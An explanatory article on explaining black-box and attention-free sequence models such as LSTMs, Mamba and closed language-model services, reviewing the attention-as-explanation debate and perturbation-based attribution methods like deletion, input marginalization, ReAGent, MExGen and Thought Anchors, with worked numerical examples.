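# Explaining black-box sequence models without attention weights

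## Sequence models whose attention cannot be read

A sequence model is a trained computer program whose input, output or both are ordered lists of tokens. A token can be a word or part of a word, one reading from a heart monitor, or one letter of DNA. Examples include translation programs, chatbots, electricity-demand forecasters and programs that predict gene activity from DNA. The model turns its input into numbers, usually probabilities. A sentiment classifier computes the probability that a film review is favourable. A language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

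People who rely on such a model often want to know which parts of the input an output depended on. A hospital, for example, may want to know which phrase in a discharge note led to a diagnosis code. *Sequential Interpretability*, a survey by Shickel and Rashidi (2020), uses a distinction made by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is insight into a model's inner workings, while a post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced after training by a procedure separate from the model. Because such an account can look right when it is wrong, researchers distinguish its faithfulness (how well it matches what drives the output) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it).

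Shickel and Rashidi considered attention weights perhaps the most widely used aid for explaining sequence models. But many models have no attention weights, and in many others the user cannot see them.

### What attention weights are

Take a classifier that has reached the last token of "not very good" and must combine the three tokens into one verdict, where a negative number means an unfavourable review. An attention layer first computes a raw score for each token, which measures how well that token matches what the current position calls for. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1 for "good". The layer then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

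α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3))

Here s_j is the raw score of token j and α_j is its attention weight. The weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Each token also has a value, which is the content it contributes. With values of −3, 0 and 2, the weighted sum is about −1.5, so the verdict is unfavourable.

Each word's contribution to the output depends on its value as well as its attention weight, so a weight of two-thirds on "not" does not necessarily mean that "not" accounts for two-thirds of the output. "Very" has a value of 0 here, so it would add nothing to the sum even with a weight of 0.9.

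A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes the scores and values from vectors and repeats the calculation many times. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a fairly small translation model with six layers of four attention units each, which already produces 24 tables of weights between the source sentence and the translation.

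### Models with no attention layers

An attention-free model is a sequence model without attention layers. The oldest family in wide use is the recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, controls this memory with gates. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token and the previous state, that set how much of the memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) works similarly but has two gates instead of three. In both models, the gates control the memory as a whole, and none of them is a weight on an earlier token.

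A convolutional network slides short filters along the sequence instead of keeping a running memory. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring tokens. With filters of width 3, one layer covers three tokens and ten stacked layers cover 21. The filter weights are the same for every input, so they cannot show what mattered in a particular input.

State-space models return to the recurrent state with a simpler update:

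h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

The new state h_t is the old state multiplied by A_t, plus the current input x_t multiplied by B_t. A further multiplication turns the state into the layer's output. In a one-number version with A_t = 0.9, B_t = 1 and a starting state of zero, the values from the earlier example (−3, 0, 2) produce the states −3, −2.7 and −0.43. The layer retains only the last number, and you can't tell from it that "not" lowered the state and "good" raised it.

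In Mamba, the best-known model of this family, A_t and B_t vary with the token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) called such models selective and proposed them to address the weakness of earlier state-space models on text. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule with a single step size Δ_t that controls both terms. A large step makes the old state fade faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged. If A_t fell to 0.1 at "good" in the example, with B_t still at 1, the final state would be +1.73 and the verdict would flip.

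Someone who can read every A_t can work backwards to find that "not" contributed 0.9 × 0.9 × (−3) = −2.43 in the original run. Researchers have derived attention-like matrices from Mamba in roughly this way. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) used such matrices in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* because Mamba has no readily accessible attention matrices of its own. The derivation requires the model's internal values, so people without access to them cannot use it.

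RWKV, xLSTM and Hyena also recur in this literature, and *FON* (2026) lists all three as attention-free. RWKV is a recurrent language model designed to train in parallel, as a Transformer does. xLSTM extends the LSTM with new gates and a bigger memory. Hyena replaces attention with very long convolutions, and a small auxiliary network generates their filters.

### Where these models stand in 2026

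Lahoti and colleagues, who developed the rival Mamba-3, say Transformers remain the industry standard. The main reason to look for alternatives is the computation and memory that Transformers need. An attention layer compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work of processing a text grows with the square of its length and the stored data grows with every token, whereas a recurrent state stays the same size. In the developers' own tests at 1.5 billion parameters, the strongest version of Mamba-3 beat a Transformer by an average of 2.2 percentage points across language tasks. That is a good result, though the models tested were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

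At large scale, recurrent layers appear mostly in hybrids, which keep some attention layers and replace the rest, often with state-space or "linear attention" layers. The name "linear attention" is misleading because these layers compress the past into a fixed-size state. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that individual past tokens are then no longer directly retrievable. The shares below are based on the layer counts that *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives for several hybrids.

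| Model | Recurrent-state layers | Full attention layers | Share with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 24 | 4 | 14% |
| Nemotron-H (56B) | 54 | 10 | 16% |
| Nemotron-H (47B) | 45 | 5 | 10% |

Full attention is still in use. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, compared 11 high-performing models with published weights and found that explicit retrieval of individual tokens persists among them. In a hybrid model, though, the attention weights cover only part of the computation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the attention layers retrieve a token and the linear layers help determine which one. A user who read only the attention weights of such a model would see the retrieval but miss much of what determined it.

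### When attention exists but stays out of reach

Attention weights are most often unavailable because a company runs the model on its own machines and customers can only send and receive text. Customers often do not know what kind of model they are querying, either. In an inventory of 59 model releases, Tan and colleagues marked the architecture as undisclosed wherever the developer had published too little to identify it.

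Software can also make the attention weights unavailable to someone who has the whole model. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes exactly the same attention output as ordinary code, but it works through the sequence in blocks and keeps running totals. It never writes the complete table of weights to the graphics processor's main memory, which is a large part of why it is fast. This obstacle is minor because the model's owner can rerun the input with slower code that stores the table, although the memory required grows with the square of the text's length.

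The level of access determines what an outsider can measure. A user who sees only the text of an answer can't tell how likely the other answers were, and has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question n times and counting the answers. The standard error of such an estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the probability of the answer. For p near one half and 100 repetitions, this is about 0.05.

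With log-probabilities, the service also returns the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. If changing the input moves a token's log-probability from −0.48 to −0.60, its probability has fallen from 0.62 to 0.55. One query per version shows this drop, whereas 100 text-only samples of each version would not be enough to distinguish it from chance. Full access to the weights adds everything else, including attention, where it exists, and gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a token's internal representation changes.

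Services for closed models provide one of the two lower levels of access, depending on the provider and often on the particular model. Services that return log-probabilities usually limit them to a short list of the most likely tokens at each position. Providers also change these options, so it is best to check the documentation for the exact model before designing a measurement.

A black-box model here is one that a user queries without using its weights or internal values. A researcher with full access to a model may still choose to treat it as a black box. Many writers, including Shickel and Rashidi, use the term more loosely for any neural network that is hard to understand. A method is model-agnostic if it needs only inputs and outputs, so it works equally well on an LSTM, on Mamba and on a service of unknown design. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also call gradient methods model-agnostic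 because these methods work with any architecture, but a customer of a closed service cannot compute a gradient.

### Attention was never a settled explanation

Being unable to read a model's attention weights would be a serious limitation if the weights reliably showed why the model produced its output. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they do.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested LSTM models with one attention layer on classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They ranked the words of each input by attention weight and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. On film reviews the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On a set of newsgroup posts it was between 0.05 and 0.14.

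They then kept the rest of the model fixed and looked for different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged, which they often found. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They suggested this probably happens because a recurrent network mixes the words together before attention is applied, so the weight on a position is not a weight on the word there.

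Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the swapped weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single output number, and it is unsurprising that some other combination works. A second possible explanation does not make the first one false, either. They also showed that some of the test cases were poor. On a news-classification task, a model with all weights forced to be equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention, so attention was doing little there that could need explaining.

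In their most telling test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and gave them to a much simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, the simple network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while weighting the words differently. So the learned weights do carry information about which words matter. But on most of the datasets, they could train such an imitator to predict about as well as the original, so they advised caution to anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention.

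Much of this evidence comes from small recurrent classifiers, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observed, and may not carry over to Transformers. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention in Transformers contains errors, and that a suitably reduced form of the weights has a causal role in the output.

The translation experiment of Ferrando and Costa-jussà shows how both camps can be partly right. They took the source word with the highest attention weight as the model's match for each translated word, and compared these matches with human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. The error rate was 47.7%, against 21.0% for GIZA++, an old statistical alignment program. In most of the errors, the highest weight went to the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. The model had learned to give one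 of these tokens a value close to zero, like "very" in the example above, so a large weight there meant that it used little of the German sentence and relied on the English words already written. For example, it can predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and" with almost no help from the German. The weights were a poor guide to which words matched, but they did show how much the model was using the source sentence. Seeing this required the value vectors as well as the weights, and therefore full access to the model.

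### Working from the outside

Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out, which measures how a model's output changes when a word is removed. They warned against treating leave-one-out as the truth, and it has real defects. But it measures a definite effect, and anyone who can query a model can use it without access to the model's internals.

A model can be explained from outside by changing its input and recording how its output changes. Suppose a closed classifier gives "not very good" a 0.10 probability of being favourable. The user perturbs the input, meaning they change it deliberately, by deleting one word at a time. Deleting "not" raises the probability to, say, 0.95, and deleting "very" raises it to 0.12, so the estimated dependence is 0.85 for "not" and 0.02 for "very". These differences can be read directly when the input has three tokens, but with 3,000 tokens, or an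 output that is itself a long text, they need to be condensed into attribution scores (one number per input part, for its contribution to a chosen output) or a map of which input token affects which output token. The user then checks the explanation for faithfulness, for instance by testing whether deleting the highest-scoring words changes the output more than deleting the same number of words at random.

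## Making the changed inputs

Deleting a word shows what the model would have produced without it, while other perturbations show how it responds to different changes. Below are five ways to change the word "great" in "It's also, clearly, great fun", a line from a film review that Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) used in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*.

| Perturbation | Changed sentence | Question it answers |
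|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It's also, clearly, fun. | What if the word were absent? |
| Placeholder token | It's also, clearly, (mask) fun. | What if the word were unknown? |
| Fixed baseline | "Great" becomes a row of zeros inside the model | What if the position held a neutral value? |
| Plausible alternative | It's also, clearly, good fun. | What if a different word stood there? |
| Rewriting | It's also, sadly, a bit dull. | What if the text had said something else? |

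Replacing a token with a placeholder keeps the sequence at its original length. Common placeholders are a mask token, the token that stands for unknown words, and the padding token that software adds to make inputs equally long. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains models that read both images and text. It replaces words of the question with padding and holds the generated answer fixed, so every query measures the same answer.

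A fixed baseline suits numerical data, where it might be zero or the average of the series. The baseline is not always neutral, since a zero in a heart-rate recording means the heart has stopped. In text, the baseline replaces a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), but a customer of a closed service cannot change embeddings.

Plausible alternatives usually come from a second language model, which proposes words that fit the gap. DNA needs no such model because each position has only three other letters to try. Rewriting can also repair the grammar around a change. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write neutral substitutes, on the grounds that leaving words out breaks the grammar and makes generated text erratic. Others have rewritten whole sentences with a variational autoencoder, a network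 that generates variations on its input. But if a rewrite changes six words, the user cannot tell which of them changed the output. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that rewrites by large language models read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's output.

The choice of perturbation can change the result a lot. Kim and colleagues used a sentence about a film that a classifier had rated positive with a probability of 0.979, and replaced the comma before "great". The probability fell to 0.890 with a padding token, 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". The comma's apparent effect is therefore 0.089, 0.002 or 0.522, depending on the replacement. A comma has no sentiment, so the drop of 0.089 probably comes from the padding token itself.

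### What changes without attention layers

Someone with full access to a Transformer can hide a token by blocking attention to it, without changing the text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) did this because removing tokens would have shifted the positions of the rest and required retokenizing the text. An attention-free model has no attention to block, so every change has to be made to the input.

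Placeholders are a problem because many of these models have no trained mask token. BERT, a Transformer, was trained with many mask tokens because it learned by predicting hidden words, but an LSTM classifier or a Mamba language model normally learns without them. Kim and colleagues tested an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, and left the mask token out of their comparison because it never appears while a classifier is learning its task. The unknown-word token is a better choice if the training text contained enough rare words. Padding may be no better than a mask, since software often skips padded positions during training.

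In recurrent models, deleting a word can also change the output by shortening the sequence. In the one-number state-space model described earlier, with A_t = 0.9, "not very good" ends in a state of −0.43, to which "very" contributes nothing. If "very" is deleted, "not" fades once instead of twice before the end, and the final state is 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. The output changes by 0.27 only because the sequence is shorter.

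A placeholder with a value of 0 would avoid this if it left the memory unchanged. In Mamba it may change the memory, because A_t depends on the token. Suppose the placeholder replacing "very" has an A_t of 0.1. The states are then −3, −0.3 and +1.73, and the verdict flips. This happens because the placeholder erased most of "not", but a user would conclude that "very" was decisive.

Both cases occur because a change at one position in a recurrent model can alter every state after it. In a convolutional network, the change spreads only as far as the filters reach, which is 21 tokens for the ten-layer example above.

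The state can also leak from one query into the next. Some software keeps the recurrent state after a call so that a long sequence can arrive in pieces. If the one-number model processes "not very good" twice without a reset, the second run starts at −0.43, where the first run ended, and finishes at −0.74. The user has to reset the state before each query, or open a new conversation with any memory feature off. Sending the unchanged input again at intervals is a simple way to check for leaks, since its output should stay the same apart from small numerical noise.

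### Inputs unlike the training data

Most perturbed inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data. A model's behaviour on them may therefore show little about how it behaves on ordinary text.

The best-known demonstration is *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), which introduced input reduction. This method removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues applied it to three models with LSTM layers. One had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When input reduction cut the question to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

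This was typical. The reduced questions about passages averaged 2.3 words, and in a task on whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence was cut to an average of 1.5 words. People, unlike the model, did much worse on the reduced passage questions, with their score falling from 81 to 32 out of 100. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences to a model of a different design, it also made the same prediction 81% of the time.

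The evidence that deletion gives wrong explanations is mixed. One passage named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practised. Removing "Broncos" left the model's confidence almost unchanged. Feng and colleagues argue that a low score for "Broncos" is then correct, because the model made little use of the word, and that the fault lies in the model. But the importance scores were also unstable. In another question, removing one low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

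They traced the problem to overconfidence and retrained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Because this fix requires retraining, only the model's owner can apply it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that off-distribution inputs matter even when the aim is to explain one particular trained model. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on strange inputs it partly reflects accidents of training. The paper rejects the common argument that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. It holds that the cause is clear, since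 the user changed the input and the output changed as a result.

Their example is a BERT model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token always gives the same input, a lone mask, which was not in the training data for this task. Suppose one training run produces a model that rates the lone mask 0.5, and a second produces one that rates it 0.9. If both rate "great" 0.95, the word scores 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the two models give real words identical ratings.

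Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a relative, RoBERTa, on two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the input was to the model. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Rows of zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion by up to 4.7 points more than blocked attention. Training on inputs with missing words improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods.

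The mask token probably won't work as well for attention-free models, since both models in the experiment were trained with mask tokens. Averaging over plausible words did worst, often by more than 10 points, but accuracy is a questionable measure of that method. When a language model refills half of a favourable review, the result can be fluent but unfavourable, and a classifier that correctly labels it unfavourable is counted as wrong.

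Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured more directly how strange the changed inputs were. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google language model. One was fine-tuned to classify film reviews and the other to follow instructions in general. An input counted as off-distribution if its text was less probable than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of the original sentences would also qualify. The figures below are for words that an erasure method picked as important.

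| Change to the important words | Off-distribution, fine-tuned model | Off-distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erase them | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Fluent replacement by a trained editor model | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the classifier tolerant of gaps in its input. The general-purpose version is closer to what customers of a commercial service query, and almost every placeholder was off-distribution for it. This casts doubt on the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that replacing a word with a mask token, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", introduces no off-distribution artifacts. Gemma-2b is only one model, but anyone who relies on a mask token in a language model should test it first.

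Deleting words worked better than replacing them with placeholders in Gemma-2b, but whether deletion is good enough may depend on the length of the text. *ICE* (2026) scored explanations of current language models twice, once by deleting words and once by filling the gaps with retrieved text. On short texts, deletion tended to give higher scores, by as much as 44 percentage points for Llama 3.2. On long film reviews, infilling gave higher scores for most models (91.8% against 71.3% for Llama 3.2), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. *Noiser* (2025) adds small amounts of noise to word embeddings instead of replacing words, but this again requires access to the model's internals.

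### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization as a remedy. Instead of blanking word i, it tries the words that could stand in its place and averages the results, weighting each by how likely it is there:

p(y | x without i) = Σ_w p(y | x with w at i) · q(w | x without i)

Here y is the output under study, p is the black box's probability and q is the replacement model's, in this case BERT's. Take "not very good" again, which the classifier gives a 0.10 probability of being favourable. Suppose the replacement model fills the first position with "not" with probability 0.5, "really" with 0.3 and "still" with 0.2. If the classifier gives those three versions probabilities of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.90, the weighted average is 0.05 + 0.285 + 0.18 = 0.515. The estimated effect of "not" is therefore 0.515 − 0.10, or about 0.42, compared with 0.85 under deletion.

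The method needs only the black box's outputs, but it needs many of them. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and each requires a separate query. Kim and colleagues skipped words with a likelihood below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 queries per position and hardly changed the scores. A threshold of 0.001 left 33 queries, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full vocabulary. Neutral words should score low, and on 500 film-review sentences they averaged 0.053, compared with 0.175 with padding tokens.

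The explanation depends on the replacement model as well as on the black box. With standard BERT as the replacement model, "movie" scored 0.631 and "film" 0.256 in one explanation. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.321 and 0.007, although the classifier being explained had not changed.

The worked example also shows a more basic weakness, because half of the average comes from "not" itself. If q is the probability the replacement model gives the original word, the measured effect is (1 − q) times the effect of switching to the other candidates. A word that its neighbours make predictable therefore scores close to zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Double Trouble* with "a good stepping stone", where BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The word's score stayed near zero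 even after they randomized the classifier's weights, which should have changed any explanation of the classifier.

The near-zero score for "stepping" accurately reflects that the word adds almost no information once a reader has seen "stone". But it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know which words the classifier uses.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence across three datasets that input marginalization beats plain deletion. They noted that the original test had favoured input marginalization because the test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Removing a single word barely hurt their classifiers' accuracy, so replacing it instead could help little. BERT's suggestions did improve LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time, on several of their tests. Plausible replacements therefore seem most useful when a method changes many words at once.

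### Replacing many words at a time

ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator) does this for language models. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, start from random importance scores and repeat a short cycle. They pick 30% of the input tokens at random, replace them with RoBERTa's suggestions, and measure Δp, the fall in the probability of the output token under study. They then update every score:

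change in score = ± ln((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp))

Each round adds an amount to the total for each replaced token and subtracts the same amount from the total for every other token. Suppose the input mentions Tennessee and the model's next word is "Nashville". If a round replaces "Tennessee" and the probability of "Nashville" falls by 0.4, every replaced token gains 0.85 and every other token loses 0.85. Irrelevant words sometimes gain along with "Tennessee" but lose in other rounds, so their totals separate from its total over many rounds. By default the process stops when replacing the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens still leaves "Nashville" among the model's three most likely next words. A softmax then converts the totals into the final scores.

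In Zhao and Shan's tests on six language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons with seven other methods. It needs the probability of a specified token, so it works only on services that return the log-probability of that token.

Plausible replacements mainly made the process faster. It took an average of 108 to 364 rounds per output token with RoBERTa's suggestions, depending on the model, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. But random words scored higher in all six models on one faithfulness measure, how far the output shifts when important tokens are blanked out. They also scored higher in four of the six on the other, how well the important tokens preserve the output on their own. Both measures blank tokens with zeros, so the off-distribution objection applies to them too.

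A newer proposal does without the outside replacement model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the weights in the average from the language model they are explaining. A language model predicts only forwards, so they use Bayes' rule to include the words after the gap:

q(w) ∝ p(w | earlier words) · p(later words | earlier words, w)

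The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its average probability over all words that could fill the gap. The formula uses only next-token probabilities, so it should apply equally to Mamba or an LSTM language model. However, the exact calculation requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which in practice means running the model locally.

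Shilpika and colleagues ran a small test, using seven prompts on eight models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt began with the label "Passage", and the second half of that word received a negative score, meaning the response would have been more probable with other tokens there. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model's rambling answer became coherent. Predictable words still scored close to zero, as they do with input marginalization, because the average again includes the original word.

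## Measuring how the output changed

Comparing a classifier's outputs is simple because each version of the input produces one number, and the numbers can be subtracted. A text generator's outputs can't be compared this way. The generator also usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its output may change even when the input doesn't. Two outputs can also have the same meaning but different wording. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy".

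The user therefore has to decide what to compare.

| What the user compares | What the service must return | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer, held fixed | Log-probabilities | How strongly does the input support these words? |
| Similarity of a new answer to the original | Text | How far does the answer move when the model writes it again? |
| Two samples of many answers each | Text, many times over | Has the range of answers shifted by more than chance? |

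### Holding the original answer fixed

If the service returns log-probabilities, the user can keep the answer that the model gave to the original input, append it to each changed input and see how probable it is there. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, include this option in their method, MExGen. The score is an average over the answer's tokens:

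S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the input and y_1 to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. If the answer is a single token, S is that token's log-probability, as with a classifier.

Suppose a model reads a short biography and answers "Houston, Texas", treated here as two tokens with probabilities 0.80 and 0.98. The average log-probability is −0.12. Removing the sentence that names Houston lowers the probability of "Houston" to 0.05 and the average to −1.51, so the sentence's score, which is the drop in the average, is 1.39. "Texas" contributes nothing to this score because its probability is still 0.98 when "Houston" comes right before it, although without the sentence the model would probably not have mentioned Texas. In a fixed answer, earlier words can make later ones predictable, which can hide the later words' dependence on the input. Averaging also lowers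 the score when most of the answer doesn't depend on the sentence. If "Houston" were the only token that did in a 20-token answer, the same drop in its probability would give a score of 0.14.

Fixed-answer scoring needs only one query per version and has no sampling noise. However, it requires access to the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a service that lists only the most likely tokens may leave out one that has become improbable.

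### Comparing new answers with the original

When only the output text is available, the user runs the model on each changed input and scores how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns the output into a number, and they tested five that need only text. Sim compares embeddings of the two answers, while BERT uses BERTScore, which matches them word by word. BART and SUMM use a second model to compute the probability of the original answer given the new one as input. Log NLI estimates whether the new answer follows logically from the original.

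Their own example shows that similarity scores can be low even when the new answer is as good as the original. A model is given a passage about Beyoncé and answers a question about her birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". With a shorter context, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well, but its similarity to the original answer is 0.4. When the context no longer mentions Houston, the model's output is that the answer is not there, and the similarity is 0.01.

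MExGen saves queries by scoring large units first. An article of 40 sentences with 20 words each needs 800 queries if the user deletes one word at a time. MExGen first deletes one sentence at a time, which takes 40 queries, and rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It then splits only the sentences that exceed a threshold and rank among the top few. Splitting three sentences into words adds 60 queries, for a total of about 100. But if two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so both can score low and MExGen may never score their words.

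To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of each input until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured how much the output changed. A larger area under the curve of output change against tokens deleted means that the ranking put influential parts first. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library. The areas are comparable only within a row, because the scalarizer differs between models.

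| Model and task | MExGen, best version | MExGen, leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, question answering (SQuAD) | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, question answering (SQuAD) | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

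MExGen performed best on seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, all except Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail. Plain leave-one-out was nearly as good as the more elaborate versions. The test deletes text, as MExGen does, so it probably favours MExGen somewhat.

MExGen also did better than simply asking the model which parts of the input mattered. With the small Granite-3.3 model and fixed-answer scoring, MExGen's area on the one-sentence summaries was 18.9, against 9.5 for the model's own ranking. The gap was smaller with the much larger DeepSeek-V3, especially on CNN/Daily Mail, where the areas were 14.1 and 13.5.

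The choice of scalarizer affected the explanations considerably. For DistilBART on XSUM, the rankings from the five text-only scalarizers correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95, but with the ranking from fixed-answer scoring at only 0.43 to 0.58. Explanations produced with fixed-answer scoring did best when evaluated with a different scalarizer, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it where log-probabilities are available, and BERT or Sim otherwise.

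In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, however, 64% preferred the BERT explanations and 31% preferred fixed-answer scoring. Similarly, 57% thought the BERT explanations better reflected how the model had produced its summary, against 35% for fixed-answer scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations made with text-only access may sometimes be no worse. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants could not see what drove the model, so their answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

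### Support for the words or the whole effect

The low correlations may partly reflect flaws in the similarity measures, but fixed and regenerated answers also measure different things. Scoring a fixed answer measures how much the input supports those particular words, while regenerating the answer measures the whole effect of a change, including any effect through text the model writes before the answer.

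The difference between scoring a fixed output and generating a new one matters most for reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt gives a price of £40 and the model copies it into its reasoning. If the user deletes the price from the prompt but keeps the reasoning fixed, the final answer may stay just as probable, which makes the price appear not to matter. But if the model has to reason again without the price, the answer changes.

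Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found a similar gap within the reasoning itself. Using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. They cut off each solution at every sentence in turn. In one test they forced the model to state its final answer there, and in the other they let it continue reasoning to the end. They ran each test 100 times per sentence.

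For the regenerated answers, they measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

importance = Σ_a p′(a) · ln(p′(a) / p(a))

A sentence's importance is the sum over all answers a of p′(a) × ln(p′(a)/p(a)), where p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is the share when the model writes something else in its place. Suppose 80% of runs reach "19" and 20% reach "20" with the sentence, compared with 30% and 70% when it is replaced. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacements that differed enough in meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little about the sentence's effect.

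One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this rise, because at sentence 13 the model had chosen the right method but had not yet done the calculation.

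Across all 20 solutions, sentences that carry out calculations were the most important when measured with forced answers. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had more importance when measured with regenerated answers. Both results make sense, because a calculation supplies the number while the plan determines which calculation the model does. But regeneration takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so covering every sentence in one takes about 14,400 continuations. Regeneration also requires a model that can resume from partly written reasoning. If a service hides the reasoning, the user can only change the prompt and regenerate everything.

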